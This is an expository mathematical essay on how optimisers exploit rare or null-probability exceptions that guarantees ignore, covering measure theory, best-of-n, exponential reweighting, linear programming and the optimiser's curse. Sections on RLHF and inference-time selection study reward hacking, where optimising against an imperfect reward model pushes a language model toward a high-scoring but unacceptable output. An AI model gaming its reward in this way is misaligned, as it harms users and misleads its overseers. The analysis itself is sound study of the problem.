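# How optimisers exploit rare exceptions that a guarantee ignores, and how to guard against it

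## What a guarantee that holds almost everywhere leaves out

Mathematicians, statisticians and engineers often prove that a property holds "almost everywhere", "with probability one" or "on average". Such a guarantee concerns cases drawn at random. It leaves out exceptions where the property may fail, because a random draw has little or no chance of landing on them. There can be infinitely many such exceptions.

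Ignoring these exceptions is harmless for many purposes. An average, for example, does not depend on what happens on a set of probability zero. But people also use guaranteed quantities to choose the design with the highest score or the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Such a choice is not random, so it can fall on an exception even if the exceptions have probability zero.

### The basic terms

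A *measure* is a rule that assigns a size to sets, generalising length, area and volume. Lebesgue measure, the ordinary measure on the number line, gives the interval from 0.2 to 0.5 a size of 0.3. A probability distribution is a measure whose total size is 1. The *reference distribution* is the one under which somebody states a guarantee or tests a system. One example is the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, which gives every stretch a probability equal to its length.

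A *null set*, or measure-zero set, is a set of size zero, such as the single point x = 1. Hunter's lecture notes *Measure Theory* (2011) define a property as holding *almost everywhere* if it holds at every point outside some null set. For example, "x is smaller than 1" holds almost everywhere on the interval from 0 to 1, failing only at x = 1. A guarantee's *exception set* is the set of cases where it fails.

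The *supremum* of a function is the smallest number that none of its values exceeds. The *essential supremum* is the smallest number that its values exceed only on a null set. A function that equals 7 at x = 0.5 and 0 everywhere else has a supremum of 7 and an essential supremum of 0. Changing a function on a null set never changes its essential supremum. Hunter uses the ordinary supremum symbol for the essential supremum, remarking that analysts rarely want the ordinary supremum where the two differ. Optimisation is one of the fields where they do want the ordinary supremum.

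Four more terms describe the choice itself, illustrated here by a school choosing a mathematics textbook. The *true objective* is what the designer wants, in this case that pupils understand mathematics. The *proxy* is the score that stands in for it, such as test marks. An *optimiser* is any procedure that chooses an option because it scores highly, such as a committee that adopts whichever textbook produced the best marks. *Regret* is the true value lost by choosing the option with the highest proxy score instead of the best one. If the best textbook would have raised understanding by 10 points and the adopted one raises it by 6, the regret is 4 points.

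### Two examples on the interval from 0 to 1

Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, with the uniform distribution as the reference distribution. The true value of an option x is x itself, except at x = 1, where it is −100. The proxy score is x for every option. The proxy and the true value agree almost everywhere, so someone who compares them on randomly drawn options will, with probability one, never see a disagreement. The average true value and the average proxy score are both 0.5. But an optimiser that maximises the proxy picks x = 1, the only option where the proxy is wrong, and gets a true value of −100. Options just below 1 have true values arbitrarily close to 1, so the regret, measured against the supremum of the true value, is 101.

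An ordinary optimiser can fall into this trap. A procedure that climbs the slope of the proxy and stops at the edge of the permitted range ends at exactly 1, even if it never had any information about what happens there.

In the other example, the error is in the proxy. The true value is x at every point, including x = 1. The proxy is also x, except at x = 0.2, where it spikes to 50. The spike changes no average, so the mean score is still 0.5, the mean error is 0, and the proxy still correlates perfectly with the true value over random draws. But the maximiser now picks x = 0.2 instead of x = 1 and gets a true value of 0.2 instead of 1, a regret of 0.8. Any spike higher than 1 would cause the same regret, because regret depends on the true value at the chosen point. If the spike's location were uniformly random, the expected true value of the choice would be 0.5, the same as from picking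 an option at random.

The spike is harder for an optimiser to find than the trap. An optimiser will find it by checking every option, or by working out from the formula where the largest value lies. One that starts at a typical point and follows the slope upwards will end at x = 1 and miss the spike.

### Which exceptions do harm

Most one-point errors on the interval don't change what a maximiser chooses. The table compares the trap and the spike with three other cases.

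| True value | Proxy | Option chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, but −100 at x = 1 | x | 1 | 101 |
| x | x, but 50 at x = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| x, but −100 at x = 0.4 | x | 1 | 0 |
| x | x, but −50 at x = 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| x, but 10 at x = 0.7 | x | 1 | 9 |

Neither a disaster nor an unfairly low proxy score at x = 0.4 does any harm, because the maximiser has no reason to choose that point. A maximiser lands on an exception only if the error raises the proxy score above every ordinary score, or if the exception sits where the ordinary score already peaks. The last row shows a different kind of loss. The maximiser avoids the exception at 0.7 and misses the high true value there, but it still gets the value of 1 that the proxy indicated.

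Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a general bound that captures this asymmetry. Their subject is how to learn a policy, a rule for what to do in each state, from a fixed record of past experience, but the bound holds for any set of options. Write V(x) for the true value of option x, V* for the best true value, and P(x) for the proxy score. Then

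regret ≤ inf { [V* − V(x)] + [V(x) − P(x)] } + sup { P(x) − V(x) },

where "inf" (the infimum, the counterpart of the supremum) picks the option that makes its bracketed sum smallest, and "sup" picks the option with the largest overestimate. The argument is short. Call the chosen option c. Since c has the highest score, P(c) is at least P(x) for every other x. So V* − V(c) is at most [V* − P(x)] + [P(c) − V(c)]. The left bracket may use whichever x makes it smallest, and the right bracket cannot exceed the largest overestimate anywhere.

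The infimum term is small as long as at least one good option has a score that is not much too low, but the supremum term is small only if no option has a score that is much too high. In the trap at x = 1 the two terms are 0 and 101, and for the spike at 0.2 they are −49 and 49.8, which add to 0.8. In both cases the bound equals the actual regret. The bound needs the ordinary supremum. If it used the essential supremum, which is all that an almost-everywhere guarantee controls, the inequality would be false, because the essential supremum of the overestimate is 0 in both examples.

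Buckman and colleagues also argue, without proof, that overestimates usually do real damage in practice. In most realistic tasks, bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and the data leave the value of most policies uncertain. An optimiser that simply picks the policy with the highest estimated value will therefore tend to select an overestimated one, which will probably be bad.

### Zero probability and one in a billion

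The exceptions so far have had a probability of exactly zero. An exception with a probability of one in a billion behaves differently under search, even though the difference in probability is tiny.

In *Minimization by Random Search Techniques*, Solis and Wets (1981) study algorithms that generate points at random and keep the best one so far. They consider the function x² with its value at x = 1 changed to −10. This is now the minimum, but a random search will never find it unless the algorithm specifically tests x = 1. They therefore aim for the essential infimum instead of the infimum. Like the essential supremum, it ignores sets of zero volume, and here it is 0. They prove that a random search gets arbitrarily close to it with probability one, provided the sampling cannot miss any set of positive volume for ever.

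For the maximiser on the interval, this theorem implies that a random search will miss the spike at the single point 0.2. If the spike is widened to cover a stretch of length one billionth, starting at 0.2, the average proxy score rises by only about 0.00000005, and a million random tests have roughly one chance in a thousand of hitting the spike even once. But the essential supremum of the proxy jumps from 1 to 50, so the theorem now guarantees that a sufficiently long random search *will* reach the spike. If each draw is uniform, this takes a billion draws on average. An optimiser that works purely by random sampling will therefore miss a null set, but it will eventually find a set that is merely rare.

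*Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) gives an example of the same divide in a simple evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm takes a random step from its current point and moves only if the new point is at least as good. It tries to minimise x, but a penalty of 1 applies on a barrier set between −1 and 0. If the barrier is a Cantor set of measure zero, which contains no unbroken interval, the algorithm gets past it with probability one. A "fat" Cantor set also contains no unbroken interval but has positive measure, and in simulations that start just above it with small steps, the algorithm gets stuck with positive probability. The usual fat Cantor set has measure one half, so it isn't rare, but the two barriers look much alike, and only their measure determines whether random steps are certain to get past them.

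If the proxy and the true value are both continuous functions on the interval and agree almost everywhere, they agree at every point, because a disagreement at any point would extend to a small neighbourhood of positive length. Continuity therefore rules out exceptions of measure zero, but it does not rule out a steep, continuous spike one billionth wide.

### Exceptions on a digital computer

A computer has finitely many possible inputs. The common 32-bit number format, for example, has about 2³², or 4.3 billion, distinct values. If the reference distribution gives each value the same probability, a one-point exception has a probability of about one in 4.3 billion, and only the empty set is null. Most exceptions in practice are therefore rare sets, even where the underlying mathematics describes them as null sets. However, a test procedure can give some inputs a probability of exactly zero.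 Python's standard random-number function returns values from 0 up to but not including 1, so a test that draws x from it never reaches the trap at x = 1.

A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, and these form a null set within the real numbers, so a theorem that holds for almost every real number could fail on every input the machine receives. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) show that this can happen in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*. Automatic differentiation computes the derivatives needed to train neural networks, and earlier work had proved it correct almost everywhere for a large class of programs. It can go wrong where a function has a kink. The function ReLU(x) is x for positive x and 0 otherwise, and standard software takes its derivative at 0 to be 0. The program ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x,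 so its true derivative is 1, but at x = 0 the software returns 0. Lee and colleagues add up many such pieces, one with its kink at each representable number. The resulting program only adds a constant to its input, yet automatic differentiation gives the wrong derivative at every number the machine can represent.

That program is contrived, and they also show that ordinary networks do far better. The remedy is to measure the exceptions as a share of the representable values. For networks with a separate additive constant (a bias) for every unit, the software computes the correct derivative wherever one exists. The settings where no derivative exists make up at most n/2³² of all settings in the 32-bit format, where n is the total number of kinks in the network's units. For a million ReLU units, that is about one in 4,300. The corresponding set of real numbers has measure zero, so knowing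 that a set is "null" may not help us estimate how often its members occur on an actual machine. Rounding creates further exceptions.

### Null sets that lie close to every point

It is possible to keep a safe distance from a null set that is a single point, but not from one that is *dense*, meaning that it has members arbitrarily close to every point. The standard example is the set of rational numbers (the fractions) between 0 and 1, since every interval in that range, however short, contains a fraction. To show that this set is null, Hunter lists the fractions in a sequence, picks any small number ε, and covers the first fraction with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, the third with one of length ε/8, and so on. The lengths add up to ε, which can be as small as one likes, so the set has measure zero.

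Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with a classifier meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It answers correctly for every irrational number and wrongly for every rational one. Its accuracy is perfect on real numbers drawn at random, even though there are errors arbitrarily close to each of them. On a computer it would get every number wrong, since every number in the usual binary formats is rational.

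Tanay and Griffin built the example to examine a conjecture about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) had suggested that such inputs might be extremely improbable and yet dense, "much like the rational numbers", which would explain why tests never turn them up although one lies near virtually every test case. Tanay and Griffin doubt this because nobody had described how a trained network would acquire such a strange pattern of errors. They propose instead that the boundary between two classes can pass close to the data. In a space of many dimensions, a random nudge will seldom point towards that boundary, but a deliberate one can. This would explain adversarial examples without requiring a dense scatter of improbable errors. Dense null sets are proven to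 exist in mathematics, but whether they explain the errors of neural networks is disputed.

### Random cases and chosen cases

The original guarantee still holds. If x is drawn uniformly from the interval, the proxy x misstates the true value with probability zero, even with the trap at x = 1. But at the option with the highest score, the proxy misstates the true value by 101. The mistake is to treat the guarantee about random draws as if it also covered the highest-scoring option.

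A set is null only relative to a distribution. Similarly, Devroye and Krzyzak (2002) note that the essential infimum, the best value one can hope to reach by independent random sampling, depends heavily on the sampling distribution. An exact maximiser has a degenerate distribution that puts all its probability on the option it selects, so the set containing only x = 1 has probability one under it. Weaker forms of selection, such as keeping the best of n random draws, have distributions between the original one and this degenerate one, and density ratios measure how far they have moved from the original. A tester could draw a trillion options from the uniform distribution, find the proxy right every time, and still have no evidence about the trap at x = 1.

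## How selection makes a negligible set the likely outcome

A guarantee describes options drawn from the reference distribution, whereas an optimiser's choices follow a distribution of their own. Write R(E) for the probability that a reference draw lands in the exception set E, and Q(E) for the probability that the optimiser's choice lands there. The *density ratio* w(x) is the number of times likelier option x is under Q than under R. If no option becomes more than M times likelier, then

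Q(E) = ∫_E w(x) dR(x) ≤ M · R(E).

The integral adds up the reference probability of the exceptions, with each part multiplied by its density ratio, so replacing every ratio with M cannot make the total smaller. Suppose E has a reference probability of one in a million. If M is 10, the probability that the optimiser chooses an exception is at most one in 100,000. If M is a million, the bound equals 1 and offers no protection.

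A weaker condition is enough for null exceptions. Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to R if every set that has probability zero under R also has probability zero under Q, even if the density ratio has no upper limit. For example, let R be the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and let Q have the density 1/(2√x), which grows without limit near 0. Every null set under R is still null under Q, but the interval from 0 to one millionth has a probability of one in a thousand under Q, a thousand times its probability under R. The increase is even greater for shorter intervals starting at 0. Absolute continuity therefore keeps an optimiser off null exceptions, but only a cap on the density ratio limits how often it lands on rare ones.

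### Keeping the best of n draws

The mildest of the common models of optimisation is *best-of-n*: draw n options independently from the reference distribution and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose exceptions have probability p and outscore everything else. A single exception among the draws is then enough for the optimiser to choose it. All n draws miss the exceptions with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

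Q(E) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a million, the chance of drawing at least one exception is about 0.1% in 1,000 draws, 50% in 693,000, 63% in a million and 99.995% in ten million. A tester who examines 1,000 random options therefore has a 99.9% chance of finding no exceptions, while an optimiser that searches ten million options from the same distribution is almost certain to choose one.

Best-of-n satisfies the density-ratio bound with M = n. The optimiser can keep an exception only if at least one draw is an exception, and the chance of that is at most n times p. The ratio reaches n in an example from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), where the largest of n uniform draws has density n·xⁿ⁻¹, which equals n at x = 1. In the paper's variant with a random number of draws, the density is (λx + 1)·exp(λ(x − 1)), which peaks at λ + 1, the average number of draws.

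How close Q(E) comes to this cap depends on how the exceptions score. If being an exception is unrelated to score, Q(E) stays at p for every n. If exceptions score below everything else, the optimiser chooses one only when all n draws are exceptions, which has probability pⁿ. Suppose instead that one in a million options is an exception, that an equally rare group of sound options outscores the exceptions, and that the exceptions outscore the rest. The chance of choosing an exception then peaks at 25% at about 693,000 draws and falls to about 0.005% at ten million, because by then the draws almost certainly include one of the top-scoring sound options. More optimisation can therefore make a choice safer if the highest-scoring options are sound.

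If the exception set is null, p is 0 and the formula gives 0 for every n.

### Reweighting by score

*Exponential reweighting* multiplies each option's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy score P(x):

Q(x) = R(x) · exp(P(x)/β) / Z.

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The positive number β sets the strength of the optimisation. A large β keeps Q close to the reference distribution R, and a small β concentrates the probability on the highest scores. Q maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from R, which measures how far Q has moved from R.

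*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, states the consequence for any two options a and b:

Q(a)/Q(b) = R(a)/R(b) · exp( (P(a) − P(b))/β ).

Z cancels, so the odds between two options depend only on their reference odds and the difference in their scores. If the scores span a range of S, no option becomes more than exp(S/β) times as likely as it was under the reference, because Z is an average of the factors exp(P(x)/β) and cannot be smaller than the smallest of them. A null set stays null for every positive β, since zero times any finite factor is zero.

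Rarity gives much less protection against exponential reweighting than against best-of-n. Suppose an exception has probability one in a million and scores Δ more than all other options, which share the same score. Reweighting chooses the exception half the time when Δ/β is 13.8. If the exception has probability one in a billion, Δ/β must be 20.7. Making the exception a thousand times rarer therefore means that best-of-n needs a thousand times as many draws, while reweighting only needs Δ/β to rise by 6.9. In this sense reweighting is the stronger form of optimisation, although it is weak when β is very large, as best-of-n is when n is very small.

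*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) works through an example with three outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce outputs that get high scores from a reward model, which is trained on human judgements. The paper models this process as exponential reweighting. The true objective is the probability that an output is acceptable. The proxy is 0.6 times this probability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature that people happened to reward.

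| Output | Reference probability | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On reference draws the proxy looks good. Its correlation with acceptability is about 0.88, because output 1 beats output 2 on both counts and output 3 seldom turns up. Yet output 3 has the highest score and the lowest acceptability. Expected acceptability is 0.743 before any reweighting, and Gans shows that it falls to 0.4 as β approaches 0. The odds formula gives the values in between:

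| β | Chance of output 3 | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| no reweighting | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 6.6% | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.401 |

Moderate reweighting helps because it mostly moves probability from output 2 to output 1. Expected acceptability peaks at about 0.86 and then declines, and below a β of about 0.0083 the optimised model does worse than the original. Someone who gradually strengthened the optimisation would see improvement at first, even though the chance of output 3 was already rising.

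Output 3 is rare, but its reference probability is not zero. If it were, reweighting could never reach that output, and expected acceptability would rise towards 0.9. Selection also does no harm if the proxy is right. Gans proves that when the score equals the true acceptability of every output, exponential reweighting never lowers expected acceptability for any β.

Soft best-of-n connects the two models. It draws n options and picks one at random, with weights proportional to exp(P(x)/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that the resulting distribution approaches exponential reweighting as n grows, with the KL divergence between them shrinking in proportion to 1/n. It also shows that the distribution approaches ordinary best-of-n as β goes to 0. Soft best-of-n can pick only from the options it drew, so the density ratio is still capped at n, however small β is.

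### Exact maximisation

An exact maximiser puts probability 1 on a single option c. If the reference distribution gives c probability zero, then for the set containing only c, the inequality Q(E) ≤ M · R(E) becomes 1 ≤ M · 0, which no finite M satisfies. Absolute continuity also fails, so even exceptions with reference probability zero are no longer ruled out. If c has a positive reference probability p, the density ratio is 1/p. For equally likely 32-bit inputs, this ratio is about 4.3 billion, which is too large for the bound to be a useful safeguard.

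With null exceptions, exact maximisation can behave differently from even a very strong version of best-of-n or reweighting. Take the earlier trap at x = 1, with x as the proxy. The best of n uniform draws has an average true value of n/(n + 1), which is 0.999 for n = 999. Exponential reweighting with β = 0.001 also gives an average of 0.999. Both averages approach 1 as the optimisation gets stronger, and both methods have zero probability of selecting the trap. The exact maximiser picks x = 1 and gets a true value of −100.

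The spike at x = 0.2 causes the same kind of break. Sampling and reweighting approach the top of the interval and a true value of 1, while an exact maximiser jumps to 0.2. A designer who had watched a sampling-based optimiser improve over many orders of magnitude would have no warning of either result. Exact maximisation is also common. For example, the simplex method solves linear programs by returning a corner of the permitted region, and the corners form a null set.

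### "Each option is fine" and "every option is fine"

Proxies often contain randomness, for instance because they are estimated from noisy data. A guarantee may then be that, for any given option, the score is accurate with probability one. Optimisation requires the stronger guarantee that, with probability one, the score is accurate for every option.

Suppose a proxy scores every option x between 0 and 1 correctly except at x = U, a point chosen uniformly at random, where it spikes to 50. The probability that U equals any option fixed in advance, such as 0.3, is zero, so the score of that option is correct with probability one. But a maximiser always picks U, where the score is wrong. Each option has its own probability-zero event on which its score is wrong, and together these events cover every possible value of U.

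This cannot happen with a countable list of options, because countably many events of probability zero have a combined probability of zero. But errors with a small but nonzero probability do add up. If a million options each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of being enormously overestimated, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is, and a maximiser will then choose an overestimated option. The calculation is the same as for best-of-n.

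Brownian motion gives a less artificial example. It is a random continuous path B(t), originally a model of the jittery movement of a particle in a fluid. Its changes over separate stretches of time are independent, and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance equal to the length of the stretch. For any fixed time t, such as 0.5, the path goes both above and below B(t) within every stretch of time that starts at t, however short, with probability one. At any given later moment the path is above B(t) with probability one half, so the chance that it goes above B(t) during such a stretch is at least one half, no matter how short the stretch is. By Blumenthal's zero-one law, events that depend only on the path's behaviour immediately after t have probability 0 or 1, so the probability that the path goes above B(t) in every such stretch is 1. By symmetry, the same is true of going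 below.

Suppose we select the moment when the path is highest between time 0 and time 1. With probability one, there is exactly one such moment, and it lies strictly between 0 and 1. The path does not rise above its value at that moment in the rest of the interval, so a property that holds with probability one at each fixed time fails with probability one at the selected time. The two facts are consistent because the maximum has probability zero of falling at any particular time, such as 0.5.

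Dvoretzky, Erdos and Kakutani, in *Nonincrease Everywhere of the Brownian Motion Process* (1961), warn against confusing properties that almost surely hold at every time with those that almost surely hold at almost every time. The weaker kind is usually easy to prove. One shows that the property holds with probability one at time 0, shifts the argument to any other fixed time, and averages over times to conclude that the failures have total length zero. Proving that there are no failures usually requires reducing the problem to countably many points. They illustrate the gap with local maxima, the moments when a path is higher than just before and just after. Any given moment has probability zero of being a local maximum, yet almost every path has local maxima at a dense null set of times, like the fractions.

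Dvoretzky and colleagues also prove that, with probability one, a Brownian path has no "point of increase", a time when no slightly earlier value is higher and no slightly later value is lower. They describe a plausible argument that such points are plentiful. Turning a Brownian path upside down after a fixed time gives another Brownian motion. Turning it upside down after a local maximum makes it rise where it used to fall, which creates a point of increase, and paths have plenty of local maxima. The argument fails because the maximum is selected by looking at the path rather than fixed in advance.

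The argument goes wrong because nobody can recognise a maximum without seeing what the path does next. The turning rule still holds at the first time the path reaches the value 1, which an observer can identify as it happens. The path is then at its highest value so far, yet it rises above 1 immediately afterwards. So the guarantee can still hold when a choice depends on the data, provided the choice uses no information about the behaviour the guarantee describes. A maximiser that sees the whole path does use that information.

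### How accurate a proxy has to be

An optimiser can rely on a proxy whose error is small at *every* option. Suppose the proxy score P(x) differs from the true value V(x) by at most ε for each x, and let c be the option with the highest score. For any other option x,

V(c) ≥ P(c) − ε ≥ P(x) − ε ≥ V(x) − 2ε.

The outer steps follow from the error bound, and the middle step holds because c has the highest score. Since this is true for every x, the regret is at most 2ε. The general bound of Buckman and colleagues also gives 2ε, since each of its two terms is then at most ε.

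The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose one option has a true value of 1, another has a true value of 0.8, and the proxy scores both at 0.9. The error is 0.1 for each option, but an optimiser that picks the worse one has a regret of 0.2, twice the error. An optimiser that stops at a score within δ of the highest has a regret of at most 2ε + δ.

Zero average error gives no such bound. Suppose two equally likely options, A and B, have true values of 10 and 0, but the proxy scores A at 0 and B at 10. The errors are −10 and +10, which average to zero, but the optimiser picks B, for a regret of 10. Replacing 10 with a larger number can make the regret arbitrarily large.

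Averaging the absolute errors, so that they cannot cancel, does not fix this. If the trap at x = 1 has a true value of −K instead of −100, the average absolute error under the uniform distribution is still zero, but the regret is K + 1.

A limit on the density ratio makes average error informative again. If the ratio is at most M, the average size of the error under Q is at most M times its average size under R, by the same reasoning as the bound on Q(E). For example, if a proxy is off by 0.001 on average under R and the optimiser keeps the best of 10 draws, M is 10 and the chosen option's score is off by at most 0.01 on average. Quantilisers cap the density ratio by design, because they choose at random from a top-scoring share of the reference distribution.

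The cap also makes it hard to choose good options that the reference distribution almost never produces. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a related limit for methods that sample replies from a language model and select among them with an imperfect reward model. For any such method, there are cases in which its regret cannot fall below a level that depends on the reward model's error and the language model's *coverage*. Coverage is roughly how much probability the language model already gives to the replies that a better policy would choose.

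### When a better proxy leads to a better choice

Designers often improve a proxy step by step, for example by collecting more data, producing successive versions P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Whether the optimiser's choices also improve depends on the sense in which these versions approach the true value V.

*Uniform convergence* means that the largest error over all options shrinks to zero. If the largest error of version n is εₙ, the regret is at most 2εₙ, so it shrinks to zero too.

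A proxy can converge to the true value almost everywhere and in mean while the option that maximises it remains a poor choice. Let the true value of each option x from 0 to 1 be x itself, and let the proxy Pₙ(x) also be x, except strictly between 0.2 and 0.2 + 1/n, where it is 2. The average size of the error is less than 2/n, so the proxy converges in mean. It also converges at every option, because any fixed x lies outside the shrinking stretch once n is large enough. But maximising any version selects an option inside the stretch, and the regret approaches 0.8 as n grows. Although each option's score is correct from some version onwards, no version scores every option correctly, so the order of words matters here as it did with Brownian motion.

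Uniform convergence is more than a maximiser needs. Rockafellar and Wets, in their textbook *Variational Analysis*, develop *epi-convergence*, which mathematicians designed for approximating minimisation problems. Its mirror image for maximisation, hypo-convergence, requires the following at every option x:

- Along every sequence of options xₙ that approaches x, the scores Pₙ(xₙ) must not stay above V(x) in the limit. In symbols, lim sup Pₙ(xₙ) ≤ V(x).
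- Along at least one sequence of options xₙ that approaches x, the scores must reach V(x) in the limit. In symbols, lim inf Pₙ(xₙ) ≥ V(x).

If the options cₙ that maximise the scores Pₙ approach some option c, these conditions ensure that c maximises the true value V. For any other option y, there is a sequence yₙ approaching y along which the scores Pₙ(yₙ) reach V(y) in the limit. Since cₙ has the highest score under Pₙ, Pₙ(cₙ) ≥ Pₙ(yₙ). In the limit, the left side is at most V(c) and the right side is at least V(y), so V(c) ≥ V(y).

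The requirements limit overestimates more tightly than underestimates, much like the bound of Buckman and colleagues. The moving stretch near 0.2 breaks the condition on overestimates, because the options 0.2 + 1/(2n) approach 0.2 while their scores stay at 2. If instead the proxy equals x except between 0.4 and 0.4 + 1/n, where it is −50, its largest error never drops below 50, so it does not converge uniformly. It does hypo-converge, however, and from n = 2 onwards every version leads the maximiser to the best option, x = 1.

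The theorem has two limits. It cannot cover the trap at x = 1, because functions cannot hypo-converge to one that drops suddenly at a single point. It also concerns only the option that the choices approach, and the choices themselves may be worse. If V is continuous at that option, their true values approach the best value too, but otherwise they may not. In the earlier example with a true value of 10 at x = 0.7, suppose the proxy puts this peak slightly too far to the right, at 0.7 + 1/n. The versions of the proxy hypo-converge and the choices approach 0.7, the best option. But each choice misses the true peak and has a true value of only 0.7 + 1/n, so the regret approaches 9.3.

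## Decision problems whose optimum sits on the exception

An exact maximiser can lie in a null set, and in linear programming it routinely does. A *linear program* is the problem of maximising or minimising a weighted sum of decision variables subject to linear constraints. Planners use linear programs to schedule production, blend fuels and route goods.

### Why the best plan is a corner

Suppose a plant makes x tonnes of one paint and y tonnes of another, and earns the same profit per tonne on both. It has 8 hours of machine time and 9 hours of labour, so a plan must satisfy x + 2y ≤ 8 and 3x + y ≤ 9, with neither quantity negative. The feasible plans form a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 4). The total x + y is highest at the corner (2, 3), where it equals 5.

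If the feasible region has corners and an optimum exists, some corner is optimal. From an optimal plan that is not a corner, one can move slightly in some direction, or equally far in the opposite direction, without breaking a constraint. Because profit is linear, if one move lowered it, the other would raise it, which is impossible at an optimum. Profit is therefore constant along this line, and one can follow the line until another constraint becomes *tight*, meaning that the plan meets it with nothing to spare. Repeating this step leads to a corner.

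With n variables, n tight constraints determine each corner, so there are finitely many corners and they have measure zero. If the region has positive volume, almost every feasible plan has slack in every constraint, but at least n constraints are tight at the optimal corner.

This matters when the coefficients are slightly wrong. Suppose each of the four coefficients in the paint example may be off by up to 0.1%. At worst, all four are too low, which shrinks the feasible region by a factor of 1.001 in each direction and removes 0.2% of its area. The other 99.8% of plans remain feasible whatever the errors are. But if the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the optimal plan has a one-half chance of exceeding the available machine time and the same chance of exceeding the available labour, so it remains feasible only a quarter of the time.

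The 0.2% figure applies only to two variables. With 1,000 variables, the same shrinkage would remove 63% of the volume, because most of a high-dimensional region lies near its boundary. Plans with almost nothing to spare are therefore common in large programs, even though plans with exactly nothing to spare still form a null set.

### What small errors did to 90 optimal plans

In the paint example the plan overshoots its limits by at most 0.1%, which a plant could probably tolerate. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, looked for larger violations in 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a collection of test problems. Their later survey, *Robust optimization* (2002), describes the procedure. They treated a coefficient as exact if it was in an equality constraint or equalled a fraction with a denominator of at most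 100. The rest, such as −8.598819, looked like measurements or forecasts that nobody could know to so many digits. They changed these coefficients at random by up to 0.01% and checked whether the original optimal plan still satisfied the constraints.

In 13 of the 90 programs, the plan violated some constraint by more than 50% of the constraint's limit (its right-hand side). *Robust Optimization*, by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, adds that the violation exceeded 100% in 6 of those 13 and reached 210,000% in the program PILOT4.

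One constraint of PILOT4 shows how such small errors can do so much damage. It requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.387. At the optimal plan, one positive term contributes about 104,958 and seven negative terms subtract about 104,935, which leaves exactly the required amount. If the seven negative coefficients are off by 0.1%, the sum can fall by 104.9, or about 450% of the requirement. When Ben-Tal and colleagues tried random errors of up to 0.1%, the plan broke this constraint half the time, and in 18% of cases the sum fell short by more than 150% of the requirement. The 2002 survey gives the same 450% and 18% for errors of 0.01%, but this must be a slip, since errors of that size could cause a shortfall of at most 45%. The violation of 210,000% must therefore have occurred in a different constraint.

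The remedy was to compute *robust* plans, which satisfy the constraints for every set of coefficients within a stated range. With a range of 0.1%, the robust plan's objective was less than 1% worse than the optimal corner's in every program. The errors were hypothetical, however, and most of the 90 optimal plans did not fail badly.

Robustness can mean giving up more performance when there are no errors. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also designed an antenna from 40 rings, choosing a weight for each ring so that the antenna responds strongly in the desired directions and weakly elsewhere. The target response was between 0.9 and 1 in the desired directions, and the optimal design had an unwanted response of 0.018. When they simulated 100 antennas whose weights were off by up to 0.1%, the unwanted response ranged from 97 to 536. A robust design had an unwanted response of 0.065 with exact weights,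 more than three times the theoretical optimum, but stayed below 0.072 even with errors of 2%.

### The optimiser's curse

The errors in these linear programs occur after the optimiser has chosen a plan. If the scores themselves contain errors, the optimiser tends to choose options because of those errors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the estimated value of the chosen option is then too high on average, even if the estimate for each option is unbiased.

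Suppose three options all have a true value of 0, and their estimates A, B and C have independent errors from the standard normal distribution. For any three numbers, the gap between the largest and the smallest is half the sum of the three pairwise gaps:

max − min = ( |A − B| + |B − C| + |C − A| ) / 2.

Each difference, such as A − B, is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so its average size is 2/√π, or about 1.128. The average gap between the largest and smallest estimates is therefore 3/√π. By symmetry, the largest estimate is on average as far above 0 as the smallest is below it, so

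E[max] = 3/(2√π) ≈ 0.846.

A decision-maker who picks the highest estimate will therefore overestimate its value by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. With 10 equally good options the figure is 1.54, and with 1,000 it is 3.24. There is no regret in this example, because all the options are equally good, but the decision-maker will be disappointed.

The average overestimate cannot be negative when the estimates are unbiased. Let b be the truly best option and c the one with the highest estimate. Then

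E[P(c)] ≥ E[P(b)] = V(b) ≥ E[V(c)],

where P is the estimate and V the true value. The argument doesn't require the errors to be independent or normal. A fresh estimate of c, with an unbiased error independent of the first round, removes the bias, because c was not chosen for the new error.

### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true value before anyone sees the estimate. Suppose true values have a normal prior with mean μ and variance s², and each estimate adds an independent normal error with variance σ². The average true value of an option, given its estimate P, is then

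μ + k(P − μ), where k = s²/(s² + σ²).

This *posterior mean* moves the estimate towards the prior mean, and moves noisier estimates further. If μ is 0 and both variances are 1, then k is one half. With three options, the highest estimate averages 1.20 and that option's true value averages 0.60, so halving the estimate gives the right answer on average.

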